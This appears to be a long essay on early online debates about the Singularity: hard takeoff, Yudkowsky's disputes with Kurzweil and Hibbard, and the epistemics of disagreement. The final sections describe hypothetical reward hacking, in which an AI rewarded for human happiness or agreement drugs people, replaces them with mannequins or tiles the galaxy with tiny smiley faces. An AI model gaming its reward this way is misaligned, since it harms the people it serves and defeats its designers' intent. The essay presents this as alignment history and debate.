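| Jupiter brain | A computer as massive as a giant planet | Transhumanist speculation about the limits of computing |
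| Seed AI | A self-improving program | Yudkowsky's writings of the late 1990s |
| Friendly, with a capital F | Reliably good for people | Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute |
| Foom | A hard takeoff | The noise of something going up in flames |

Some people who disagreed also used the private vocabulary. Leitl wrote that any AI seed that went critical was "defaulted for Blight", meaning that it would lead to catastrophe by default. He plainly had the background, and he still thought that nobody should build such a seed.

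The term "seed AI" added some precision. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky separated a program's intelligence from its efficiency and its computing power, and asked how much each gain in intelligence would help the program find the next. Suppose an improvement worth one point leads to another worth *r* points, which leads to another worth *r*², and so on. If *r* is one half, the gains are 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never add up to more than 2, so the program stalls. If *r* is 1 or more, their total grows without limit. Yudkowsky called the point where self-improvement starts to sustain itself the "Transcend Point". Two people who disagree about takeoff can use this to state their disagreement precisely, as one about whether *r* will stay above 1.

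Yudkowsky wrote that the seed AI hypothesis amounts to postulating a Transcend Point. The name makes this assumption easy to forget, because seeds grow. Anyone who says "when somebody builds a seed AI" has already granted that people can write a program that passes that point. In September 1998, Hanson asked what Yudkowsky based his fast growth estimates on, if not on other cases of growing intelligence. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, "I designed the thing", and said this was how he thought it would work. His design was on paper, so the estimate rested on his own judgement of it. He later wrote at length about the returns on self-improvement in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he called the subject "An Open Problem" in the title of one of the last chapters.

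Capitalizing "Friendly" was useful because it distinguished having good goals from being pleasant, since a charming machine can still have terrible goals. The distinction helped people ask more precise questions. Early in 2001, a participant in a discussion called *Re: Six theses on superintelligence* asked what the Friendly "supergoal" should be and how anyone could make sure that the AI interpreted it in a Friendly way.

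But the word also suggested that there was one such quality and people could build it into a machine. Leitl disputed both ideas. When he wrote that he wouldn't trust anyone "who goes on two legs" to build a runaway AI, "Friendly, friendly, or no", Yudkowsky replied, "Okay, turn the problem over to a Friendly AI." But a human would have to build that AI first. Yudkowsky also wrote that at most one of them was thinking clearly, and that a Friendly AI would one day see which of them had the better argument, which didn't help anyone trying to decide in 2002.

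### How Kurzweil lost the Singularity

On 11 June 2002, Vinge and Kurzweil took questions online in the *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil*. Ben Goertzel then suggested on SL4 that Kurzweil wanted to nudge the Singularity in a better direction. Yudkowsky disagreed at length in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, a 15 June message that combines an argument, a diagnosis of Kurzweil and a claim about who owns a word.

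The argument is about speed. Yudkowsky had asked Kurzweil at a recent conference why AIs thinking a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology. Kurzweil had replied that this was another reason to expect Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computer chip power, to stay on course. Yudkowsky found the reply bizarre, and it is certainly incomplete. At that speed, a year of thought takes about 32 seconds, and a ten-year research programme that needed only thought would take about five minutes. It would be strange if that didn't make chips improve faster.

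Kurzweil could have answered some of this by pointing out that research also needs factories and experiments. If a new chip takes six months to design and six months to make and test, infinitely fast designers only halve the time. He could also have said that the curve already includes the help that each generation of tools gives the next. His account of accelerating returns, which a member had quoted to the Extropians in *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*, relies on this positive feedback. As chips become harder to improve, faster minds might keep progress on schedule. But he would still have had to explain why the extra speed would roughly cancel the extra difficulty, when even a doubling of the pace would bend his curve.

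Yudkowsky was also puzzled that Kurzweil expected superhuman AI in 2029 but didn't expect it to "tear the fabric of human understanding" until 2040. (In the chat, Kurzweil's date was the mid-2040s.) Yudkowsky had asked him about this in the chat, and Kurzweil had replied that a machine that could pass for human in conversation wouldn't transform the world at once. People would need many more such machines, which would have to develop into true superintelligences, and all this would have to combine with nanotechnology and mature. Yudkowsky didn't mention this answer to SL4. He could fairly have called it weak, since Kurzweil had also said that machines would be soaring past human intelligence by 2029, but he should have let his readers judge it.

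Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil's worldview prevented him from understanding the Singularity. He said Kurzweil defended whatever was easiest to defend on television and gradually came to believe it. In his view, Kurzweil wanted the Singularity to be inevitable, so he couldn't admit that anyone's actions would affect it.

The chat partly supports this. When a programmer asked how to help, Kurzweil said the Singularity would emerge from thousands of smaller advances, though he named several fields. Yudkowsky asked what the speakers would say to the first team building a self-improving AI. Vinge warned that arms races were likely to end in "hellish disasters". Kurzweil doubted there would be a clear threshold and suggested "Respect your elders". But he also said people would need antiviral technologies in time to deal with engineered pathogens, so he thought some outcomes depended on what people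 did.

Kurzweil could hardly have refuted the rest of the diagnosis by arguing, because a good defense of his curves would only have confirmed that he chose positions for being easy to defend. To his credit, Yudkowsky named two things that would change his mind about Kurzweil's commitment, both of which Kurzweil could have done: urging students in his next book to enter relevant professions, and putting money into computer models of the brain.

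The claim to the word "Singularity" was the weakest part. Yudkowsky told SL4 that Kurzweil was selling "the ordinary progress of technology" under that name, while the real concept was the one "created by Vernor Vinge and preserved here". He was roughly right about Vinge's meaning. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) based the idea on technology creating greater-than-human intelligence, which Vinge expected to produce still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". But *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) had defined Kurzweil's Singularity as change so fast that it was "a rupture in the fabric of human history", which few people would call ordinary. Vinge also didn't claim exclusive rights to the word. In the chat he agreed that there were "lots of different takes" and credited the mathematician John von Neumann with a very similar idea.

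Four years earlier, Yudkowsky (1998) had handled the same problem better in *Singularity* by giving the two meanings different names. A "Horizon" was a change in the pace of progress that made the future hard to understand, and a "Transcendence" was the remaking of the world by superintelligences. He called the question of which was the "real" Singularity "a matter of semantics". With those names, he could have told SL4 that Kurzweil was predicting a Horizon and should expect a Transcendence, and Kurzweil could have replied without first having to reclaim the word "Singularity".

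Other people also argued from the definition. In *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* (29 September 2000), a list member called Emlyn was puzzled by talk of a slow singularity, because exponential growth "doesn't really have a slow option". But exponential growth can be slow. Something that grows by 2% a year takes 35 years to double.

By 2006 Yudkowsky had found a reason to doubt his own explanations of other people's mistakes. He had been reading about the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a detailed story more likely than a simpler one it contains. In one experiment, 85% of 142 students thought that Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In *Re: Anti-singularity spam* (3 May 2006), he wrote that Kurzweil had made this mistake in his book by including far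 too many details. He suspected that Kurzweil didn't know the research, but noted that adding this explanation could only make his criticism less likely to be true. For example, if there is an 80% chance that Kurzweil made the mistake, and a 50% chance that ignorance was the cause if he did, the chance of both is only 40%.

He therefore dropped the explanation from his criticism. He also called Kurzweil "serious" and "honest", and said that a proper critique would have to pick a detail and show at length that it was wrong. He admitted that he had discovered this research only in 2003 and had thrown out all his earlier futurism. If he had applied the same rule in 2002, he would have kept the argument about million-to-one minds and cut most of the message.

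### Crocker's Rules

The forums also had a norm for inviting criticism, called Crocker's Rules. A person who declares them allows everyone else to put information ahead of politeness when talking to them. According to *Crocker's rules* on the LessWrong wiki, it's their own fault if they take offence. The rules bind only the person who declares them and don't entitle that person to be rude to others. They are named after Lee Daniel Crocker, an early contributor to Wikipedia and the correspondent whom Yudkowsky had put on his "sane" list in March 1999.

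The idea is sensible because people often soften a criticism until its target misses it, or keep quiet to avoid a quarrel. If the host of a mailing list declares the rules, a nervous member may finally tell him that his favourite argument has a flaw.

Being called a moron does little harm to a well-known person, since everyone has already formed an opinion of him, but the same remark may be the first thing other members learn about a newcomer. Even if the newcomer promises not to take offence, bystanders may still think less of him. In *Crocker's Rules*, a LessWrong member who was considering the rules asked whether someone who used them for long would lose status by looking like a pushover, and noted that the usual descriptions included no results from anyone who had tested the rules. A reader commenting on LWN's *Too many lords, not enough stewards* (2018) thought they were a good starting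 point for an individual but "not a great guide for communication in general".

Critics who used the rules to speak bluntly to a host also took a risk. The host had promised not to be offended, but he still ran the list, and his admirers had made no such promise. The people with the most to gain from frank criticism could therefore declare the rules at little risk to themselves, but those best placed to offer it had reason to stay polite.

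The rules also don't help anyone tell an argument from a diagnosis. "Your worldview stops you from seeing this" and "Your third step doesn't follow" are equally frank, but the listener can learn what to fix only from the second. Yudkowsky sometimes took care to make this distinction. In *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (18 March 2000), he apologized for using the word "stupid" so often in an argument with a member called den Otter. He explained that he had meant the reasoning den Otter attributed to a Power, which he thought no mind that intelligent would follow, and not den Otter.

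People could correct one another without any special rules. In August 2001, Dan Clemmensen told the Extropians that the Singularity was "a simple forward extrapolation of well-understood phenomena". Anders Sandberg, a fellow transhumanist, replied in *Re: origin of ideas, civilization, reading list* that the growth of technology, the feedback from enhanced intelligence, and their interaction with culture and economics were "hardly simple or well-understood". He did not try to explain why Clemmensen had thought otherwise.

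## When is it reasonable to discount someone who disagrees?

Nobody has time to investigate every objection, so everyone discounts some critics. It is hard to tell a critic who has found a flaw from one who hasn't understood the argument. Economists and philosophers have written a good deal about this problem, and several people in the AI forums knew the economists' work. Hanson co-wrote one of the main papers, and Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Finney commented on it.

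### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people can't disagree about the probability of an event if three conditions hold, even if they have seen quite different evidence. First, they have the same prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if neither had any private information. Second, they both update correctly on what they learn. Third, their current estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

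Suppose Ann and Ben have a coin that may be biased, and they consider every degree of bias equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. Ann gets heads, so she estimates a 2/3 chance of heads on the next toss. Ben gets tails, so he estimates 1/3. When they tell each other their estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Suppose they toss four times each, and Ann gets three heads while Ben gets one. Their estimates are again 2/3 and 1/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other had, neither can tell how much evidence is behind the other's estimate. Each may give more weight to their own tosses at first, but Aumann's result implies that if they keep announcing their revised estimates, they will reach the same one.

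Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Aumann's abstract example of this is easier to follow with cards. One of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, lies face down, and Ann and Ben each estimate the probability that it is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is a 4. Each knows what kind of information the other has. If the card is a 1, Ann's estimate is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's estimate. But Ben can't rule out a 3, in which case Ann wouldn't know his estimate.

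The difference disappears when they talk. Ben says "one third", so Ann learns that the card isn't a 4. Ann says "still one half". She would have dropped to zero if the card were high, so Ben learns from her unchanged answer that it is a 1 or a 2, and he moves to one half as well. On a mailing list, a critic who reads the reply and still objects may also be giving others new information, though people tend to see it as stubbornness.

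Nobody on the lists met Aumann's conditions exactly. He noted that people who respect each other often disagree heartily. He suggested that each may suspect the other of some systematic bias, as someone who claims superior insight does.

### Are disagreements honest?

*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) reviews later work which found that similar results hold under much weaker assumptions. People needn't be perfectly rational, or certain that the other person is honest. If both think there is only a small chance that either is irrational or dishonest, their estimates can differ only a little.

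In their example, John and Mary both see a car speeding away. John says it is six years old and Mary says three. In real life Mary can usually predict that John's next guess will still be above three. If he were making full use of her opinion, she couldn't predict which side of her estimate he would land on. (De Blanc's puzzle about shock levels used a similar rule for one person's beliefs over time.)

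The most important assumption is that people share a common prior. Cowen and Hanson think people start out believing they reason better than others, before they have any evidence for it. John, for example, believes this about himself, but he can also see that if he had been Mary, he would have believed it about Mary. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. They call this sort of self-flattery "dishonest" because people criticise it in others, and so break a rule they expect others to keep. These people aren't lying, because they have usually deceived themselves.

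Cowen and Hanson call someone "meta-rational" if they seek the truth, understand the theory of disagreement and don't favour themselves. To estimate how rare such people are, they supposed that one in ten thousand of two million academics is meta-rational, and that each academic has had a thousand long conversations with random colleagues. About ten pairs of meta-rational academics should then have met and stopped disagreeing on matters where self-flattery plays a part. Cowen and Hanson knew of no such pairs, with the possible exception of "cult-like or fan-like relationships", where admiration is an obvious alternative explanation for the agreement. The estimate is crude, since ten quiet pairs would be easy to miss. But in any forum with an admired host, his admirers' agreement likewise adds little evidence that he is right.

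Cowen and Hanson also listed some commonly suggested signs of self-deception, including emotional arousal, self-interest and ignorance of the standard mental biases. A Singularitarian could cite emotional arousal to discount a frightened critic, and the critic could cite self-interest in reply, because the Singularitarian works for an institute that depends on the idea. Cowen and Hanson warned that self-deceivers would stress whichever signs suited them. Their argument makes it likely that most people in a lasting dispute overrate themselves, but it doesn't show which people are doing so in a particular dispute.

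### Splitting the difference or standing firm

Philosophers have mostly studied disagreements between equals. Kelly (2006) counts people as "epistemic peers" on a question if they match in general virtues such as intelligence and honesty and in their exposure to the evidence and arguments.

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen imagines two friends working out their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. They have equally good records, and neither is tired or drunk. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks the first friend should become much less confident in $43, and should hardly prefer it to $45. The first friend can't dismiss the other's answer by reasoning "The answer is $43, so she must have slipped", because her answer is a reason to doubt that calculation. Christensen's general principle, Independence, is that in judging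 what someone's opinion is worth, you shouldn't rely on the reasoning that led to your own opinion on the same question. You could still discount your friend's answer if she had drunk most of the wine, because that reason doesn't depend on your calculation.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and disagreement*, argues that you should give a peer's conclusions the same weight as your own. Otherwise, he says, you could come to believe you are a better judge than an adviser just by noting the times you disagreed and assuming that she made most of the mistakes.

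Kelly objects that conciliation can make the original evidence irrelevant. In a version of his example about AI takeoff, the evidence supports only a 20% belief in a hard takeoff, but two members of a mailing list misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. After learning of each other's estimates, they settle on 80%. Kelly finds it implausible that 80% is now a reasonable belief for them. Christensen agrees that it isn't, but answers that conciliation only tells people how to respond to the disagreement and isn't meant to correct every earlier mistake. Kelly's example is a useful warning for a small forum of like-minded people, whose members can compromise with each other and remain far from what the evidence supports.

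Kelly first argued that the opinions of two disagreeing peers cancel out, so someone who had read the evidence correctly could keep their view. He later accepted that a peer's opinion should carry some weight alongside the evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) recounts. Either version is hard to apply to one's own disagreements, because a person who has misread the evidence usually feels as sure as one who has read it correctly.

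Kelly raises a problem for Independence with the case of someone who denies the Holocaust out of gross ignorance. If you must set aside all your reasons for believing the Holocaust happened, he doubts that you have much basis left for discounting the denier. But you could ask what the denier has read, and the answer would often be reason enough.

In most real disputes, people don't know how their judgment compares with the other person's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they should then respond much as they would to a peer, which would cover most arguments between strangers on a mailing list. Many good philosophers reject conciliationism, however, so by its own standard its defenders ought to have doubts about it. Christensen admitted in an interview with 3:16 AM that he was probably "a bit more confident in Conciliationism than Conciliationism says I should be".

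A practical test of the reasons members of these forums gave for discounting critics is whether those reasons could be checked independently of the disagreement itself. A member could check whether a critic had read the relevant papers without relying on any opinion about takeoff. It was harder to show independently that a critic lacked imagination, because often the main evidence was that the critic expected a slow takeoff.

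### How much one objection is worth

The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Suppose a list member thinks a hard takeoff is 50% likely, and a critic then objects to the idea. A competent critic objects with probability 0.2 if a hard takeoff is true and 0.8 if it is false. An incompetent critic objects half the time either way, so his objection carries no information. If the member thinks this critic is 80% likely to be competent, the chances of hearing an objection are:

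- if a hard takeoff is true: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.26
- if it is false: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74

Starting from 50%, the member's belief should fall to 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.74), or 26%. If the critic is only 10% likely to be competent, the two chances become 0.47 and 0.53, and the belief falls only to 47%. The same criticism can therefore lower the belief by 24 percentage points or by 3, depending on how competent the member thinks the critic is. This gives anyone who wants to keep a belief an incentive to think poorly of its critics.

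Now suppose the member starts out 90% sure of a hard takeoff and again thinks the critic is 80% likely to be competent. The objection should lower the member's belief in a hard takeoff to 76%. It should also lower the member's confidence that the critic is competent from 80% to 68%, since a competent critic would probably have accepted a claim that is probably true. Both changes come from the same calculation, so the 76% already allows for the possibility that the critic is incompetent.

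It is a mistake to trust a critic less because he objected, and then to ignore the objection because he is less trusted. A member who does this returns to his original 90% confidence, having used the same belief both as a starting point and as a reason to dismiss the evidence against it.

Dismissing critics this way leads to a larger error as they accumulate. If three such critics object independently, the member's confidence should fall from 90% to 76%, then 53%, then 28%, but a member who dismisses each critic in turn stays at 90%. Real critics read the same books and each other's posts, so three objections are rarely as strong evidence as three independent ones, but they are usually still some evidence.

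A numerical example shows the same absurdity that Elga described. Suppose a critic disagrees with the member on five unrelated questions, and the member is 90% sure of each of his own answers. The member's estimate of the chance that the critic is competent falls from 80% to 13%, although nobody has checked any of the answers. The lower estimate is reasonable if the member is right to be 90% sure, but if he is overconfident, that overconfidence has made him think less of the critic.

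### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

In his short book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky attacked the habit of deferring to other people, which he called "modesty". *Book review* (2017), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, summarizes modesty as reluctance to believe that one knows better than the average person. Hal Finney had defended a strong version of it, proposing to follow the majority on most issues unless he had good and convincing reasons not to.

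Yudkowsky argued that the right amount of deference depends on incentives. Anyone who finds a mistake in the price of a large company's shares can make money by trading on it, and the trading corrects the price. An amateur who thinks he has spotted such a mistake should therefore doubt himself. But the governors of Japan's central bank earned no bonus when the economy grew, and no outsider could profit by correcting their policy. Yudkowsky had sided with economics bloggers who thought the bank was creating too little money. Soon afterwards, the bank's new leaders began creating far more, and he reports that real growth reached 2.3%.

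He chose this example himself, and one growth figure can't show what caused the growth. The point about incentives doesn't depend on this example. Before 2015 almost no academics worked on AI alignment. He argues that their absence was weak evidence that nothing useful could be done, because they had little to gain from entering the field.

Yudkowsky also argued that modesty can't settle whose opinions should count. If everyone's count equally, an atheist should move a long way towards believing in God, because most people do. When he put this to someone who favoured modesty, the man answered, "Just no." But anyone who excludes religious believers is relying on his own judgement about whom to trust, so he is no longer simply being modest. If he can choose to defer only to eminent scientists, a believer can use the same reasoning to defer only to priests.

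This is a good argument against averaging everyone's opinions. It is weaker against Christensen, who lets people discount others on independent grounds, and against Cowen and Hanson, who pointed out that you can't agree with everyone when they disagree with each other.

Yudkowsky did defer to a few people, including Bostrom and Anna Salamon, a colleague who taught reasoning skills. He had spent about two months writing a script for a lesson on giving up bad plans, while Salamon wanted to improvise a lesson and see what happened. The script failed badly, and after that he hesitated to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons. The lesson gave him the kind of independent evidence about her judgement that Christensen asks for. At the time, Yudkowsky had the more impressive record, so an outsider would have told him to trust his own judgement over hers.

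In *Why Be Contrarian?*, Hanson accepted the point about incentives. Drivers with a GPS can sometimes beat the official road signs, for example, because officials want to placate residents who dislike traffic. But he didn't think broken institutions help anyone pick the right side when experts disagree. To do that reliably, a reader would have to be better than those experts, not just the general public, at judging when to trust his own reasoning. Yudkowsky had suggested some signs of good judgement, such as knowing Bayes' theorem and practising ways to avoid bias. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had given no evidence that people who show these signs do better, or do enough better to justify such large disagreements.

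Hanson guessed that Yudkowsky thought the real difference was that Yudkowsky and his associates cared more about the truth, while others were competing for status. Hanson called this "a familiar story from a great many sides in a great many disputes". He was diagnosing an opponent here too, though he labelled it a guess and had already made his argument without it.

He also allowed that someone attempting a big advance may do better by assuming they have superior judgement in that subject. This could be good advice for the founder of a research institute, but it gives nobody else a reason to believe the founder, who would be making the assumption because it is useful.

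Yudkowsky saw how his own approach could go wrong. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of the book, he warned that sloppy thinkers will "detect inadequacy every time" they look for it, and will dismiss physicists as part of a broken academic system.

### Betting on it

Hanson wanted speculative markets to deal with much of the problem of disagreement, and he regretted that Yudkowsky didn't endorse the idea. He thought Yudkowsky, like many others, was more interested in betting as a personal virtue than as an institution.

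In a prediction market, people might trade a ticket that pays $1 if there is a hard takeoff. If the ticket costs 30 cents, someone who thinks the chance is 60% expects to gain 30 cents by buying it. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% expects to gain 20 cents by selling it. Their trades move the price until neither wants to trade, and the price then serves as a shared estimate. Nobody has to decide who is shocked or unimaginative, and people who overrate their own reasoning tend to lose money.

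Cowen and Hanson explain in a footnote why disagreement is costly for a group. Suppose one person thinks a hard takeoff is 80% likely and another thinks it is 20% likely. An outsider can sell the first person a ticket for 75 cents that pays $1 if a hard takeoff happens, and sell the second a ticket for the same price that pays $1 if it doesn't. The outsider collects $1.50 and pays out $1 either way.

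Takeoff is hard to bet on, however. At 5% interest, a dollar that arrives in twenty years is worth about 38 cents today, so even someone certain of winning wouldn't pay more than that for it. People who expect a hard takeoff to kill everyone have no reason to make a bet that pays out only if it happens. Someone would also have to judge whether a takeoff had been hard. Bets on events that are sooner and easier to observe avoid these problems, but the two sides must first agree on which events would count as evidence about takeoff.

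The LessWrong Wiki took a similar view of markets. It concluded that without good markets, people could probably do no better than approximate Aumann's kind of agreement through careful discussion. It therefore described fostering such discussion as a key goal of the site.

### Bubbles and echo chambers

Members of a group also learn from each other whom to trust. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles, whose members don't hear other views, from echo chambers, whose members hear them but have already learned to think of outsiders as unreliable or dishonest. Epistemic bubbles often form by accident, as when people get their news from friends who share their politics. *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) points out that other researchers have used the two terms inconsistently.

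Hearing a missing argument can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber. If the leaders have predicted that outsiders will object, every objection seems to prove them right. But an objection proves nothing if outsiders would have objected whether or not the leaders were right, just as the incompetent critic's objection carried no information about takeoff. The shock-level scale could be misused in this way, since anyone who had learned to expect fear from people at lower levels could treat a critic's fear as confirmation.

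Distrust is sometimes reasonable. Nguyen points out that everyone has to rely on chains of trust, and that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have done well to distrust most people. He also says that some echo chambers develop a private language, but jargon alone doesn't identify an echo chamber, since physicists use plenty of it too.

If a mailing list were a bubble, its members would seldom mention well-known objections from outside, and a newcomer who raised one would surprise them. They would have no standard explanation of what was wrong with people who made such objections, so some would answer the newcomer's and a few might change their minds. Because the missing critics never posted, a reader can find these gaps in the archive only by comparing it with what people were writing elsewhere.

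Members of an echo chamber would often write about critics and explain what was wrong with them, sometimes before anyone had raised an objection. They would give the same diagnosis for very different objections. A respected member who began to doubt one of the group's central beliefs would soon lose standing. Members would also treat outside hostility as a sign that the group was right.

Evidence that members heard their critics counts against a bubble, but they may still have dismissed those critics in advance. Nguyen makes this point about studies which find that Americans of both parties visit the same news sites. Yudkowsky had heard from skeptics, since Hanson and Leitl put their doubts about a runaway AI to him directly and he discussed More's at length. A reader has to follow particular disputes to find out whether people had dismissed the skeptics in advance, checking whether a critic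 lost standing for getting something wrong or simply for objecting.

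## Two critics on the SL4 list

In the summer of 2006 Yudkowsky argued at length on SL4 with two critics, Bill Hibbard and Richard Loosemore. One argument ended with Yudkowsky promising to link to the critic's rebuttal, and the other with a ban. Both critics thought the Singularity Institute misunderstood how an intelligent machine would work, and both complained that Yudkowsky had attacked claims they had never made.

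### Happiness as a reward

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, published in a computer graphics magazine, Hibbard (2001) proposed giving intelligent machines emotions in place of laws. Engineers would first build simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones, which would be rewarded when people were happy and punished when they weren't. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and does more of whatever earns it a reward. The machines would work out how to make people happy without anyone having to write rules for it.

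Two years later, Hibbard (2003) made four complaints about the Singularity Institute's plans in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. He said the institute neglected politics, although the companies and governments that could afford the most powerful machines would give them goals like profit and military power. Its guidelines used words like "valid" and "good" without defining them. It didn't specify what a young AI should value before it was intelligent enough to work out what Friendliness meant. It also treated intelligence as Bayesian reasoning, whereas Hibbard thought learning was more basic.

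Yudkowsky replied within a day and largely accepted two of the four criticisms. He answered the complaint about undefined words with "Yes, I know", and he agreed that his theory wouldn't be finished until it specified how to teach the AI. He compared non-Bayesian reasoning to a perpetual motion machine. On politics, he listed six assumptions about AI that he thought Hibbard was making and rejected them all, including the assumption that there would be no hard takeoff. If AI turned out to be slower and government workers could understand it, he said, he might "write it off as ordinary politics".

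Hibbard started from Goertzel's suggestion that the main disagreement was over takeoff speed. He expected a long soft takeoff. He thought intelligent machines were probably decades away, because no current research was making progress on connecting words to experience. He argued that a machine can't reason well about horses unless it connects the word to the sight, sound, smell and feel of one. Getting from the first intelligent machines to the Singularity might take years or decades more, since even a very intelligent machine would need a lot of experience to acquire good judgement. He believed this would give governments time to regulate, but accepted that regulation would come too late if AI arrived too fast for the public to react.

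Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one regulation in enough detail to enforce it, which he said no advocate of regulation had yet managed. Hibbard posted a draft three days later. It required any machine that could learn, and could perform more than about 10¹⁵ operations a second, to start with human happiness as its only reward. That limit was 25 times the speed of the Japanese supercomputer he considered a likely host for the first machine intelligence. Powerful chips would stop working if somebody linked too many of them together without an inspection certificate. Hibbard admitted that he had no experience of regulation or law enforcement, and he listed ways the plan could fail, such as somebody building a human-level AI that needed only a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

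This part of the exchange worked well because Yudkowsky asked for something specific and Hibbard supplied it, which gave Yudkowsky a definite proposal to attack. In Hibbard's draft, experts would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy this definition with "euphoride", a made-up euphoric drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The AI would seem to work properly while it was too weak to replace people with mannequins.

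Hibbard answered the next day that such a machine would only be reacting to immediate rewards, which had nothing to do with intelligence. He argued that an intelligent mind would come to associate happiness with family, food, freedom and meaningful work, much as a baby's liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. He wrote that he enjoyed hearing happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of "giving her drugs or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording". But he presumably also cared about his wife in ways that had nothing to do with her voice. An AI whose only reward came from happy faces and voices might have no such reason not to drug or replace her.

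By then each man was also describing what he thought was wrong with the other side. Yudkowsky wrote that Congress was "not capable of understanding how little it knows". Hibbard added a note to his critique that accused the institute of contempt for ordinary people, and said the debate reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. But he kept reading the institute's publications. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) called the institute's newer theory an improvement because it no longer relied on the undefined words, though he thought it still neglected politics.

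### Tiny smiling faces

In June 2006 Yudkowsky asked SL4 for comments on two draft chapters for Bostrom's book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In the chapter on AI, he told a story about US Army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead, because the photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days. Yudkowsky noted in the published chapter that the story may be apocryphal. After the story, he quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal and asked whether such an AI would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

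Hibbard made three complaints on 5 June. He said he had never suggested using the army's kind of network. He argued that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, so a picture of a smiley wouldn't fool it. He also said he had changed his proposal in 2004, replacing the hard-wired recogniser with two processes that kept learning. One would learn to recognise people and their happiness, with people's agreement as its reward. The other would learn how to behave, and its reward would be the happiness that the first process recognised.

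Yudkowsky replied the next day that he had singled out Hibbard because the book's editors wanted him to quote specific people, and Hibbard had published the idea in a journal. He promised to link to any rebuttal "no matter what else happens in this conversation". He said the tank story illustrated a general problem. A network the size of a galaxy would have learned the same lesson from the same photographs, and the lesson was foolish only in comparison with what the programmers wanted. A young AI couldn't make molecular smileys, he argued, so nobody would teach it that they didn't count. Once it could make them, their number would outweigh any frowns from its trainers. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he had failed to understand the objection, but added that he had made a similar mistake himself for some years.

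On 7 June Hibbard rejected his earlier view that engineers should hard-wire the recognition of human emotions. He also asked Yudkowsky whether reinforcement learning would fail to produce intelligence or fail to produce friendliness. He thought the smiley scenario seemed to assume an AI that could take over the galaxy but was very bad at recognising people. Hibbard wanted Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version of his idea, and gave six conditions for it. For example, the AI would keep relearning how to recognise people, and it would count the dead as maximally unhappy so that it had no motive to kill unhappy people.

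Yudkowsky made the best argument in the exchange in his message of 12 June. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a human smile, but said that a very simple program could too, since it only has to check whether two images are identical. It is much harder to make a machine sort images into the categories its trainers want, because the images don't come with labels. If the researchers had wanted to detect cloudy days and the network had learned to detect tanks, they would have called the network stupid.

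He illustrated this with two datasets. The AI trains on the first, in which its trainers have labeled each item "plus" or "minus". It encounters the second after it has become a superintelligence. The table shows two rules the AI might have learned.

| Items | Trainers' label | "Human smiles" | "Anything shaped like a smile" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set: 3 human smiles | Plus | Plus | Plus |
| First set: 12 dogs, cats, boats and a car | Minus | Minus | Minus |
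| Second set: 2 human smiles | None | Plus | Plus |
| Second set: 3 tiny smileys | None | Minus | Plus |
| Second set: 13 dogs, cats, boats, galaxies and nanofactories | None | Minus | Minus |

Both rules fit all 15 training examples, so testing the AI on those examples wouldn't reveal which one it had learned. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to sort the 18 new items, and the training labels alone don't rule out any of them. The AI needs some prior tendency to prefer certain rules, and more computing power doesn't guarantee that it will prefer the one its trainers intended. Yudkowsky thought the 2004 proposal had the same problem, because an AI rewarded for human agreement might count tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement.

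Hibbard answered point by point on 15 June. He agreed that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than his own phrase, "recognize as accurately as any human". But he argued that people mostly agree on categories, or they couldn't understand one another. A sufficiently intelligent AI rewarded for agreeing with people about categories would learn the human consensus, he said, and nearly everyone agrees that a molecular smiley isn't a human. He also objected that reinforcement learning covers many possible algorithms, so one network's failure couldn't discredit them all.

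Hibbard was right that a superintelligence could learn what people mean by a smile, but knowing this wouldn't necessarily change what rewarded it. A chemist who knows what is in an artificial sweetener still finds it sweet. If the AI's reward is human agreement, its designers have to make sure the AI counts the right things as agreement, which was Yudkowsky's point about the speakers. Hibbard ended his message by again objecting to an AI that couldn't "distinguish a smiley face from a human", although Yudkowsky had already granted that it could.

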